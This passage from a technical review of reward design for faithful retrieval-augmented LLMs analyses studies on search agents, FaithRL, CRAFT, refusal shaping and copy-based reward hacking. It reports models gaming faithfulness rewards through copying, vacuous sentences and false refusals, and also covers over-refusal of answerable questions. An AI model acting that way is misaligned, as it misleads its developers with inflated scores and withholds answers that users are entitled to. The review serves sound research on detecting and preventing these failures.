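| Reads the closing date in the passage | closed in 2015 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training reinforces the first three responses equally, although the third contradicts the passage. The last is faithful and correct, but because it has two extra words, it gets the largest penalty possible in a group of four.

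### Measuring how agents use what they find

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, proposed three measures of faithfulness for search agents:

- Think–Search faithfulness is the share of search queries that follow from the reasoning just before them.
- Information–Think faithfulness is the share of reasoning passages that make use of the search results just before them.
- Think–Answer faithfulness is the share of final answers that the last piece of reasoning supports.

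The LLM Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer's words appeared in the reasoning. The table gives percentages for four seven-billion-parameter agents on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. DeSA is another agent trained on outcomes.

| Agent | Exact match | Think–Search | Information–Think | Think–Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
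| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |
| DeSA | 42.4 | 25.6 | 16.0 | 48.5 |

The agents' accuracy differs by only three points, but their Information–Think scores range from 16% to 59%. In the clearest comparison, between two versions of Search-R1, adding a reward for correct output format left accuracy almost unchanged but cut the Information–Think score by more than half. Zhou and colleagues read some of the output from the version with the format reward and found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next query without discussing what it had found. It tended to keep searching until it ran out of searches and had to answer, so its last piece of reasoning rarely contained the answer.

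These scores describe the written reasoning, and a model can use a passage without writing about it. The model that Jin and colleagues trained without search got 24.2% of the HotpotQA questions right, while the version with the format reward got 43.6%. That version must have taken many answers from the passages, even though its reasoning seldom mentioned them. The scores can also be too high, because the judge is told to check only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a passage but misreads it might pass.

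### A small bonus for faithful reasoning

Zhou and colleagues then added faithfulness to the reward:

$$R=R_{\text{exact match}}+0.05\,R_{\text{info-think}}+0.02\,R_{\text{think-answer}}$$

Claude would have been too slow and expensive to use during training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 24,000 of its verdicts. This model's verdicts matched one author's on 91 of 100 examples. They write that they gave Think–Search no weight because all the agents already scored highly on it. That is true of Search-R1, the agent they were training, but DeSA scored only 25.6% on HotpotQA.

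The version rewarded for exact match and Information–Think had the highest average accuracy. The table compares it with the two earlier versions of Search-R1. Each cell gives exact match, then Information–Think faithfulness, both in percent.

| Questions | Search-R1 | With format reward | With Information–Think reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven sets | 43.1 / 60.8 | 43.6 / 36.3 | 44.7 / 69.7 |
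| Natural Questions | 48.2 / 76.2 | 49.4 / 42.9 | 48.6 / 93.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 38.1 / 34.9 | 41.3 / 19.0 | 42.3 / 35.4 |

Accuracy and faithfulness both rose on average. Three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the small gain in accuracy is probably real, though there was only one run of the original agent to compare them with. The faithfulness gain is harder to interpret, because the same model supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

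The results for individual question sets don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that better reasoning led to better answers. Faithfulness rose most on Natural Questions, by 17 points, but accuracy rose least there, by 0.4 points. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, accuracy had its largest gain, 4.2 points, while faithfulness hardly changed. The format reward also raised accuracy on that set by 3.2 points, but it nearly halved faithfulness. The safer conclusion is that a small reward for faithful reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

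The timing of the rewards also mattered. Zhou and colleagues used exact match alone for the first pass through the data, then phased in the other reward. When they applied both from the start, Information–Think faithfulness reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking, but it could also be an ordinary trade-off, because accuracy was no lower than the original agent's 43.1%. Someone would have to read the reasoning to find out whether it had improved as much as its score.

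### Does training on outcomes make reasoning worse?

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* that an outcome reward damages a model's reasoning rather than merely failing to improve it. They studied reasoning models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which received a passage with each question and wrote out their reasoning before answering.

Correct answers often followed faulty reasoning. On questions about news articles, an LLM judge rated 67% of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answers as faithful to the article. Every sentence of the reasoning was faithful in only 6% of responses, or 39% when counting only the sentences that mattered for the answer.

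To show that these errors matter, Nie and colleagues collected correct answers with unfaithful reasoning and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the false statements in that reasoning. The DeepSeek model answered 59% of these questions unfaithfully. That rate overstates the danger, because for each case they kept whichever of five candidate questions produced the most errors.

Nie and colleagues then trained the DeepSeek model with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Its answers became more faithful, but the share of responses with entirely faithful reasoning fell. They explain that GRPO reinforces every sentence before a correct answer, including false ones.

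Longer reasoning might explain part of the fall, since it would lower this measure even if individual sentences were just as reliable. If each sentence has an independent 5% chance of being unfaithful, a ten-sentence chain is entirely faithful 60% of the time and an 80-sentence chain less than 2% of the time. In tests on another model, Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary GRPO generated about eight times as many tokens as the paper's method.

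Their remedy, FaithRL, scores the reasoning sentence by sentence. If the final answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, a support checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with the passage. The sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not, minus any penalties for repetition. A correct answer no longer earns credit for the false statements before it.

When FaithRL's checker finds an unfaithful sentence, the program also cuts the reasoning just before it and resamples the rest from the model. Suppose the model writes "The passage gives two dates" and then an unfaithful sentence, "The museum closed in 1998". The program keeps the first sentence, and the model now continues with "It closed in 2015". If the first version gets a reward of −1 and the second +1, the shared opening gets the average, 0, while the two continuations get −1 and +1, so the update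 is concentrated where the reasoning went wrong.

The table gives averages over five question sets. The first number is the percentage of faithful answers, and the second is accuracy, measured as word-overlap F1 with the reference answer.

| Model | Before training | GRPO on answers only | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
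| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL did best on both measures for all three models. On the news questions, it also reduced the share of unfaithful sentences behind the DeepSeek model's correct answers from 21% to 7.5%, as measured by a judge that was not used for the reward.

The case against outcome rewards is weaker. GRPO made one model's answers more faithful and another's much less faithful, and it hardly changed the third's. It also reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy, even on HotpotQA, which supplied part of the training data. A reward for correct answers should not lower accuracy, so this run may be a poor example of outcome-only training. Checking every sentence wasn't enough by itself either, since the DeepSeek model's answers were 67.2% faithful after FaithRL without resampling, ten percentage points lower than after ordinary GRPO.

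### Rules first, then a judge

A study of larger models found nearly the opposite. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several documents. In the full version of their method, CRAFT, the model writes a plan, lists the documents it will rely on, reasons with citations, and answers. Simple rules provide three of the four rewards:

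- The format reward is 1 if all the parts appear in the right order.
- The citation reward is 1 if the model lists exactly the documents that hold the evidence, 0.5 if it lists at least one of them, and 0 otherwise.
- The answer reward is exact match.

The fourth reward comes from an LLM judge. It checks whether the reasoning follows the plan, stays within the listed documents and leads to the answer, and whether the cited documents support its claims. The reward is the share of checks the response passes.

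Liu and colleagues also trained simpler versions, including one with only reasoning and an answer. Without the judge, this version received only the format and answer rewards, so its training was close to pure outcome training. The first number in each cell is exact match, and the second is the percentage of responses that the judge rated faithful overall.

| Questions | Before training | Answer and format rewards | Judge added |
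|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 38.4 / 76.5 | 46.2 / 81.7 | 48.0 / 83.2 |
| HotpotQA | 60.1 / 93.7 | 60.9 / 93.0 | 62.6 / 95.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 60.8 / 86.7 | 73.6 / 91.3 | 75.6 / 92.9 |

Outcome training made the reasoning more faithful on two question sets and slightly less faithful on the third. These results could differ from FaithRL's because of the larger model, or because Liu and colleagues' judge gave one verdict on the whole response instead of requiring every sentence to pass.

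Using the judge in the reward raised faithfulness by an average of 1.9 points and exact match by 1.8 across all versions of the format. The same judge supplied the reward and the faithfulness scores, so even these gains are not fully independent evidence of better reasoning. Two annotators checked 500 of the trained model's responses and agreed with the judge 93% of the time on average, but the judge had accepted 25 of the 108 responses in which they found unsupported claims.

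The citation reward needs only labels for the relevant documents, not a judge. In a comparison without the judge, adding the document list and its reward to the version with only reasoning and an answer raised exact match by 3.5 points on MuSiQue and 2.8 on HotpotQA, but lowered it by 0.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The gains on MuSiQue and HotpotQA were larger than what the judge added.

### When the documents don't hold the answer

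Standard exact-match training assumes that every question has an answer. If the search fails, a model might still earn a point by guessing, but never by refusing to answer. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) made refusal the correct answer to some questions. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three versions of each question: one with the right documents, one with the right documents plus irrelevant ones, and one with only irrelevant documents. For the last version, the reference answer was a fixed code meaning "no result".

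A correct answer or refusal earned a bonus and anything else an equal penalty, with both growing from 3 to 7 points during training. The model also got smaller rewards for format and general quality. The main addition was a relevance reward, calculated by using a ranking model to score how relevant the reasoning was to the question, then subtracting the score of the most relevant document. This reward was positive only if the reasoning scored higher than every individual document, which the model could achieve by, for example, combining facts from several. The table gives average percentages over four question sets.

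| Measure | Before training | Without relevance reward | With relevance reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals, evidence missing | 62.7 | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Correct answers, right documents only | 43.1 | 48.5 | 54.4 |
| Correct answers, irrelevant documents added | 40.0 | 44.1 | 53.5 |
| Wrong refusals, right documents only | 9.9 | 35.9 | 28.2 |

Both trained models learned to refuse, but they also refused many questions that they could have answered from the documents. The relevance reward reduced these wrong refusals without bringing them back to the original level. (The paper also reports wrong refusals with irrelevant documents added, but some of those figures can't be right. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the final model supposedly refused 86% of answerable questions and still got 35% right.)

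The correctness reward itself encourages some wrong refusals. If the model assigns probability $u$ to the documents lacking the answer and probability $a$ to its own best answer being correct, refusing has the higher expected reward whenever $u>a$, because the bonus and penalty are equal. On a hard question with $u=0.35$ and $a=0.30$, the model should refuse, even though the documents probably contain the answer. The results fit this account. Wrong refusals rose only from 7.5% to 8.8% on BeerQA, the source of the training questions, but from 9.2% to 54.6% on StrategyQA, where the model has to work out steps that the documents don't state. Penalising wrong answers less when the documents contain the answer than when they don't might help, but Rajapakse and de Rijke did not test this.

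### Is a correct answer enough?

A correct answer may be all the user wants, and answer matching appears harder to game than a judge. A judge will accept some unsupported claims, as CRAFT's did, and a policy can learn which ones, whereas a wrong date almost never matches the right one. Rewarding correct answers also indirectly rewards more faithful reasoning on average, though with a lot of noise. Before training, 21% of the sentences behind the DeepSeek model's correct answers were unfaithful, compared with 41% behind its wrong ones. For Qwen3-1.7B the figures were 8% and 20%.

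Whether correctness is enough depends on how the model is used. Someone who asks a trivia question loses nothing if the model remembers the answer instead of reading it. But a model that habitually answers from memory will fail on a company's private documents, or when a fact has changed since its training. Tests based on Wikipedia can easily miss this problem because models have usually been trained on Wikipedia. A user who wants to check the answer also needs reasoning that reflects the sources, which exact match does not directly reward. A long summary has no short reference answer to match.

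Changing the training examples can reduce a model's reliance on memory without the need for a judge. CANOE uses false passages, which make the remembered answer wrong, and Rajapakse and de Rijke use irrelevant documents, which make refusal the only correct answer. In both cases, the model gets the exact-match reward only if it takes the context into account.

Where the reasoning itself matters, the small bonuses used by Zhou and colleagues look like the safest addition. If each faithfulness score lies between 0 and 1, the two bonuses together are worth at most 0.07, so a wrong answer with perfect reasoning cannot outscore a right answer. But they trained with PPO, and the same bonuses might behave differently under GRPO. If every answer in a group is correct and half of them earn the 0.05 bonus, dividing by the standard deviation gives those answers an advantage of +1 and the rest −1, so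 the judge's scores alone determine which answers GRPO reinforces.

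## How do models earn a faithfulness reward without grounding their answers?

A model can earn a faithfulness reward by copying from its passages. The passages support a copied sentence almost automatically, so the reward rises even if the model is no better at writing supported sentences of its own. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that earned nearly the maximum reward with answers that averaged 14 words, almost three quarters of them copied.

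### Why copying pays

Pham and colleagues used questions that came with retrieved passages and needed answers of several sentences. The reward was the share of an answer's sentences that a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck accepted as supported. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in runs of five or more words that also occurred in the passages, and as authored otherwise.

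Let $\rho$ be the copied share, meaning the fraction of an answer's sentences that are copied. The checker accepts a share $s_c$ of these and a share $s_a$ of the authored sentences. Copying therefore adds $\rho s_c$ to the reward, and the model's own writing adds $(1-\rho)s_a$. Summing the two and grouping the terms that contain $\rho$ gives

$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a)$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones, the model can raise its reward by copying more. For example, suppose the checker accepts 90% of authored sentences ($s_a=0.90$) and 97% of copied ones ($s_c=0.97$). Increasing the copied share from 0.3 to 0.8 then raises the reward from 0.921 to 0.956, although the model's own sentences are no more reliable than before. To gain as much without copying more, the model would have to halve the error rate of its own sentences, from 10% to 5%.

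The gap between copied and authored sentences is often wider than in this example. When Qwen3.5-9B, before any training, answered questions from ASQA, where many questions have more than one correct short answer, the checker rejected 15.3% of its authored sentences and 4.2% of its copied ones. On ELI5, which asks for simple explanations, the figures were 23.9% and 3.0%. The checker rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones for all four models and all four question sets that Pham and colleagues examined. Picking the highest-scoring of eight answers to each question was enough to increase copying in every case.

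Human labels show the same gap between copied and authored sentences. In the RAGTruth responses, people found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones. So the gap in the checker's results isn't just because entailment models tend to accept claims that repeat the source's words. The checker is mostly right that passages support copied sentences, so a more accurate checker wouldn't remove the incentive to copy. The problem is that the reward counts copied sentences as evidence that the model can ground what it writes.

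### Earlier evidence from summaries

Researchers had noticed the same confusion in summarisation. *Faithful or Extractive?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2021) compared several summarisers and found that three automatic measures of faithfulness rose with the share of a summary's words taken from the article. The team then asked how much copying alone could improve a summariser's faithfulness.

To find out, they sorted the training data for a headline-writing task into quarters by how much of the reference headlines' wording came from the article. They trained a separate copy of the same model on each quarter, without any technique for improving faithfulness, and had three people judge each of 200 outputs.

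| Training data | Words taken from the article | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with the least copying | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Quarter with the most copying | 86.9% | 89.2% |

These four points form a curve that shows how faithful a model should be at a given level of copying. A method improves what Ladhak and colleagues call effective faithfulness only if its result lies above the curve. One existing method, which drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, raised faithfulness from 83.3% to 87.2%, but it also raised the share of borrowed words from 76.1% to 79.6%. A straight line between the two nearest points on the curve gives 87.8% faithfulness at that level of copying, so by this standard the method did no better than training on more extractive headlines would have.

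However, headlines could be faithful and still use some words that weren't in the article. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the best of the four outputs for each article, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, and only 63.6% of their words were borrowed. An automatic selector trained on those judgements reached 84.2% faithful with 64.6% borrowed, still about 2.5 points above the curve.

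The same control would help with context-based rewards. Roit and colleagues found that training on an entailment reward made summaries more faithful and shorter, but a rise in faithfulness is hard to interpret without knowing how much copying changed.

### What happened in training

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, once with GRPO on the faithfulness reward alone and several times with changes meant to prevent copying. The table gives results on ASQA test questions. An empty sentence is one that the checker would accept given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The empty-sentence column gives the share of the model's supported sentences that are empty. The last column, which the paper calls exact match, gives the share of known short answers that appear somewhere in the response. All figures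 except length are percentages.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4 | 56 | 16.9 | 1.7 | 41.8 |

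When training used the faithfulness reward alone, the reward rose by almost 12 points while exact match fell by almost 18. The share of answers containing no authored sentence rose from 15% to 81%.

Copying can't explain the whole increase in reward. Before training, the checker had accepted 95.8% of the model's copied sentences, so answers made only of such sentences would have earned about 0.958, not 0.989. The rest of the increase probably came from leaving out sentences the checker was likely to reject. Shortening an answer raises its expected reward only if the omitted sentences are riskier than the ones kept. If every sentence has a 90% chance of being accepted, the expected reward is 0.9 whether the answer has one sentence or ten.

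The same reward had a different effect on Llama-3.1-8B. The share of words it copied fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, but its answers shrank to about eight words and its exact match dropped from 35.2% to 0.5%. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made" and "A song was released," which earned a reward of 99.8%. A developer who monitored only the reward and the amount of copying would have thought this run was a success.

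### Two penalties that moved the problem

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 kept Qwen's copying almost exactly at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and more of its sentences were empty. On ELI5, its refusal rate rose from 4.3% to 45.9%.

Pham and colleagues tested only one penalty strength. They argue that a stronger penalty would reduce both the shortcuts and the gain in reward, because the policy that maximises reward minus penalty still favours whatever earns more reward. The argument is sound, but a developer might accept a smaller gain in exchange for fewer refusals, and the experiment doesn't measure that trade-off.

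They also tried to remove the incentive to copy by subtracting $\lambda$ times the share of copied words from the reward. For Qwen3.5-9B they set $\lambda$ to 0.071, the difference between the support rates of copied and authored sentences in the model's own samples. This was meant to ensure that a copied sentence would on average earn no more than an authored one. Copying fell to 11.8% of words, but the model refused 64.5% of ASQA questions, and 79.7% on average over five question sets.

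Refusals could only become so common because they earned a good reward. Even if every other answer had been perfect, those answers would have contributed only 35.5 points to the average of 92.0, so the refusals must have scored at least 0.87 on average. This means the checker usually accepted "the passages do not contain the answer" as a supported statement. But the statement was often false. Across all four models trained with the copy penalty, an LLM judge found that the passages fully or partly answered the question in 47.2% of the refusals.

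In one example, the question was about California's tax rate on lottery winnings, and the passage said that the state "does not tax California Lottery winnings". Two versions of the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, one trained with only the KL penalty and one with both penalties, replied that the passages didn't contain the answer.

The last row of the table covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of existing answers instead of sampling new ones. When the answer with the higher faithfulness reward was preferred in each pair, copying rose to 53.4%. Pham and colleagues then used only pairs in which both answers copied almost equally, and copying still rose, to 44.9%. Matching the answers on copying was therefore not enough to stop the model from learning to copy.

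### Giving credit only for authored sentences

GRPO adds to the problem because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, whether or not the model copied it. Pham and colleagues checked the effect on samples from the untrained models. Among sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would increase the probability of 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones, compared with 75.5% of the authored ones that had real support.

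Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- It isn't copied.
- The checker doesn't accept it when given the question in place of the passages, so it isn't empty.
- The checker accepts it when given the passages.

The amount of credit depends on the probability of support $p$ that the checker gives, with a threshold $\kappa$ of 0.5:

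$$\phi(p)=\max\Big\{0,\ 1-\frac{\ln p}{\ln\kappa}\Big\}$$

The credit is 0 at the threshold, 0.58 at $p=0.75$, 0.85 at $p=0.9$ and 1 at certainty, so a sentence that only just passes earns very little. The training program then pools the sentences from all the sampled answers to a question. If $r_s$ is the credit of sentence $s$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the pooled credits, the advantage is

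$$a_s=\frac{r_s-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token in the sentence receives this advantage.

Two answers to the question of when the museum closed show how ASC would compare with GRPO. The passage is again "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 2015". The first answer consists of the first two sentences in the table and has a faithfulness reward of 1. The second consists of the other two and has a reward of 0.5.

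| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | GRPO advantage | ASC advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum opened in 1998 and closed for repairs in 2015." | copied | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| "The museum closed." | empty | 0 | +1 | −0.58 |
| "It shut for repairs in 2015." | passes, $p=0.9$ | 0.85 | −1 | +1.73 |
| "A fire had damaged the roof." | unsupported | 0 | −1 | −0.58 |

GRPO reinforces the copied and empty sentences and discourages the only one in which the model states the date in its own words, while ASC does the reverse. Pham and colleagues prove that a sentence that fails any test always gets the lowest advantage in its group, which is negative if any sentence in the group earns credit. ASC needs only one more call to the checker for each authored sentence and no additional model.

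The copy test, however, depends entirely on wording. One of the right answers in the first section's example was "The museum closed for repairs in 2015". Five of its seven words appear consecutively in the passage, so ASC would give it no credit, but replacing "closed" with "shut" would earn it nearly full credit. ASC can therefore penalise a correct answer for using the same words as the context, much as an overlap metric can penalise one for using different words from the reference.

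A policy could exploit the copying test by changing one word in every five. Pham and colleagues checked for this and found that, in 17 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the trained model wrote fewer close paraphrases of passage sentences than the original model did. A smaller share of its sentences also fell just below the threshold for copying (9.2% compared with 11.3%).

### Did the remedy work?

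Pham and colleagues trained four models with three to nine billion parameters and tested each on five question sets, three of which supplied no training data. Google's Gemma-4-31B, from another developer's model family, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The table gives averages over the five sets for two of the models. "Errors" is the percentage of authored sentences the judge rejected. "Supported" is the number of authored sentences per answer that a smaller checker, not used in training, rated as supported. "Reward per sentence" is a simpler version of ASC that gives full credit for any supported sentence, copied or not. All the trained versions included a KL penalty.

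| Reward | Qwen3.5-9B: errors | Supported | Refusals | Llama-3.1-8B: errors | Supported | Words copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 4.9% | 17.9% | 1.1 | 38.0% |
| Faithfulness | 3.9% | 2.0 | 23.3% | 12.5% | 1.1 | 41.3% |
| Faithfulness with copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 79.7% | 12.2% | 1.4 | 15.5% |
| Reward per sentence | 3.1% | 2.2 | 11.8% | 10.7% | 1.0 | 42.6% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 0.2% | 10.9% | 1.6 | 24.8% |

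With ASC, the error rate fell in all 20 combinations of model and question set, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences rose in all 20, by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell below their original levels. The low error rate under the copy penalty is misleading, because that version of Qwen answered only about one question in five.

ASC's main advantage over the simpler per-sentence reward is that the model writes more. On three of the four models, the simpler reward had a slightly lower average error rate. Pham and colleagues exclude most of those results from their ranking because training increased the model's copying by more than their limit of 3 percentage points. But the increase was modest, with a median of 3.8 points. With that limit, ASC has the lowest error rate in 18 of the 20 combinations. With a limit of 10 points, it would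 have the lowest in 8.

Human annotators confirmed that errors fell, though by less than the judge model, Gemma, had estimated. For each of 250 ELI5 questions, they checked one authored sentence from the original Llama-3.1-8B and one from the ASC version, without knowing which was which. They found that the share of unsupported sentences fell by a quarter, from 33.2% to 24.8%. By Gemma's judgement, errors on ELI5 had fallen by more than a third, from 27.9% to 17.4%.

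It is less clear that whole answers improved. Two LLM judges compared the ASC versions with the original models, and ASC won 51.0% and 49.1% of the time, counting ties as half a win. Human annotators preferred the ASC answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, with the rest tied, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also preferred ASC to the faithfulness reward with a KL penalty, by 28 to 14.

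None of ASC's three tests measures whether a sentence responds to the question. On the lottery question, the model trained with ASC correctly explained the tax rules and then added a sentence about how the state pays out jackpots over 30 years. The passage supported this sentence, so it earned credit. If such additions are common, they could explain why judges saw little overall improvement despite fewer errors and more supported sentences.

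### Which parts of ASC mattered

Pham and colleagues removed one part of ASC at a time and retrained Qwen3.5-9B. Without the copy test, copying rose to 33.3% of words, above the original 28.1%, and supported authored sentences fell from 3.0 to 2.6 per answer. Without the test for empty sentences, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. The error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, also doubled to 7.5%, higher than before training.

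Keeping the three tests but giving the whole answer a single advantage made the model write slightly more supported sentences, though its error rate rose on four of the five question sets. Giving every sentence above the threshold full credit, instead of credit graded by the checker's probability, raised errors on all five sets, but by less than one percentage point each. Two runs of full ASC with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on ASQA, so the evidence for graded credit is weaker than that for the copy test and the emptiness test.

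### Fewer refusals, including the right ones

A refusal earns no credit under ASC if the checker finds it empty or unsupported. This prevents the mass refusals seen under the copy penalty, but it also discourages a model from admitting that the passages lack the answer. According to the judge, the passages did lack the answer in 85.4% of the original models' refusals. After ASC training, the models answered most of those questions, and the judge preferred the new answer to the original refusal only 32.3% of the time.

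Rajapakse and de Rijke got the opposite result when they rewarded refusals on unanswerable questions, because their models also refused many questions they could have answered. Pham and colleagues suggest combining ASC with a separate reward for justified refusals, but they haven't tested it. They also trained no model larger than nine billion parameters and did only one training run for each reward they compared with ASC.

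### The case for training models to copy

Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, treat copying as the solution. They point out that a model often ignores the passages it is given and answers from memory, and that quoting the passages prevents this and shows the reader where the answer comes from. When they compared six models' responses to 839 RAGTruth questions, the models that copied more from the passages hallucinated less.

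Coverage and density both measure how much an answer copies from its context. Coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie in copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the answer's length, so it gives more weight to long fragments. A ten-word answer with one copied fragment of six words has a coverage of 0.6 and a density of 3.6. With three fragments of two words each, the coverage is the same but the density is only 1.2.

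Long and colleagues prompted a model for several kinds of answer to 365 questions. Some answers consisted of passage sentences in a new order, some added short linking phrases, and some were revised repeatedly until they copied enough of the passage. Automatic checks removed answers that were unfaithful, irrelevant or badly written. An LLM judge picked the best of the rest, and the researchers used DPO to train another model to prefer it. For questions with known answers, the researchers added the correct answer to the end of the preferred response and a wrong answer to the end of the other high-copying responses.

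Long and colleagues' trained Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of questions correctly on FaithEval, where the passages contain false statements and an answer is correct if it matches the passage. The best competing method reached 80.2%, and CANOE, the method by Si and colleagues, reached 71.4%. The comparison favours Long and colleagues because 241 of their 365 training questions came from FaithEval, although they removed these from the test. They didn't train on ConFiQA, a similar collection, and their model scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher on it than the best competitor that also hadn't trained on it.

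The high-copying responses and the added correct and wrong answers both contributed to the gain. When Long and colleagues left out the added answers, accuracy on ConFiQA often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the high-copying responses also reduced accuracy.

Training also helped more when the passage stated the answer directly. On biedical questions where experts had readily agreed, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 75.5% to 86.9%. Where the experts had first disagreed, that model's accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell slightly. Long and colleagues explain that ambiguous passages may contain no fragment that settles the question.

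These results are compatible with those of Pham and colleagues. Long and colleagues mostly tested whether a model accepts the passage's answer over its own memory, which it can do well by copying the relevant sentence. Pham and colleagues tested whether a model's own sentences are reliable in longer explanations, which copying can't show. The training signals also differed. Long and colleagues filtered their examples for relevance and usually supplied the correct answer, so a copied sentence that missed the point was unlikely to become a preferred response.

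Long and colleagues distinguish their method from "blind copying". An earlier method they tested copied almost everything, with a coverage of 0.99 and a density of 50, but only 17.9% of its responses on FaithEval contained the correct answer. Their own model had a coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10, and 37.2% of its responses contained the correct answer.

### When a reader wants a quotation

Quotation is useful when the exact wording matters, as in a contract clause or a dosage instruction, or when the reader intends to check the answer. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) compared answers ranging from extracted text to free rewriting by GPT-4. People took three times as long to verify a cited sentence in the most freely written answers as in answers built from quotations. The share of the text that its citations supported also fell by more than half between the extracted and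 the freely written answers, but readers' ratings of usefulness more than tripled. Cutting irrelevant parts from the extracts recovered some of this usefulness while keeping the quotations.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) found a similar conflict in commercial products. The more often an engine's citations supported its statements, the less useful people found its answers, with a correlation of −0.96. The correlation comes from a small number of early systems, so the exact figure means little. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, plausibly because it often copied statements that were irrelevant to the question.

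A quotation is also only as reliable as its source. Long and colleagues warn that their method can reproduce false or biased material word for word, and they recommend human oversight in sensitive uses.

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, the model trained only on an ordinary faithfulness reward copied more but included far fewer of the correct answers. This suggests that the reward isn't enough for applications that call for verbatim quotation, although Pham and colleagues write that it is. A developer who wants quotations also needs a reward for choosing the right ones.

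*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) proposes such a reward for reasoning over long documents. It adds points for sharing word sequences with the passages that contain the evidence, subtracts points for sharing them with other passages, and also rewards a correct answer. The penalty discourages a model from copying everything, while the added points give it a reason to use the evidence. The method requires labels showing which passages matter, so it is easiest to apply to questions that someone has already answered.

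## How can a trainer tell a better answer from a better score?

A model could raise almost every score described so far by giving poor answers. Researchers have mostly addressed one weakness at a time. Paulus and colleagues also trained their model to imitate human summaries, Lian and colleagues penalised long lists of emotions, and Pham and colleagues gave no credit for copied or empty sentences. A developer starting from scratch would prefer to combine several scores, then check the trained model with an evaluation that wasn't part of the reward.

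### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering questions that call for many facts. The questions came without passages, so the team checked claims against web searches with VeriScore, the tool that Chang and colleagues used to test their BLEU-trained models. They first had to cut the time per answer from about two minutes to under five seconds. If $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $F$ the number that the search results support, the reward is

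$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to the starting model's}]$$

The first term is precision, with one added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if an LLM judge prefers the new answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The formula shows why precision alone encourages a model to leave things out. Adding a claim that has probability $q$ of being supported raises the expected first term only if $q>F/(T+1)$. An answer with nine claims, all supported, scores 0.9, so adding a tenth claim with an 85% chance of support lowers the expected score, however useful the claim would be to the reader. The detail term lowers the threshold for the tenth claim from 90% to 81% with $\lambda=0.1$, or to 89% with $\lambda=0.01$.

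Neither term measures whether a claim is relevant to the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

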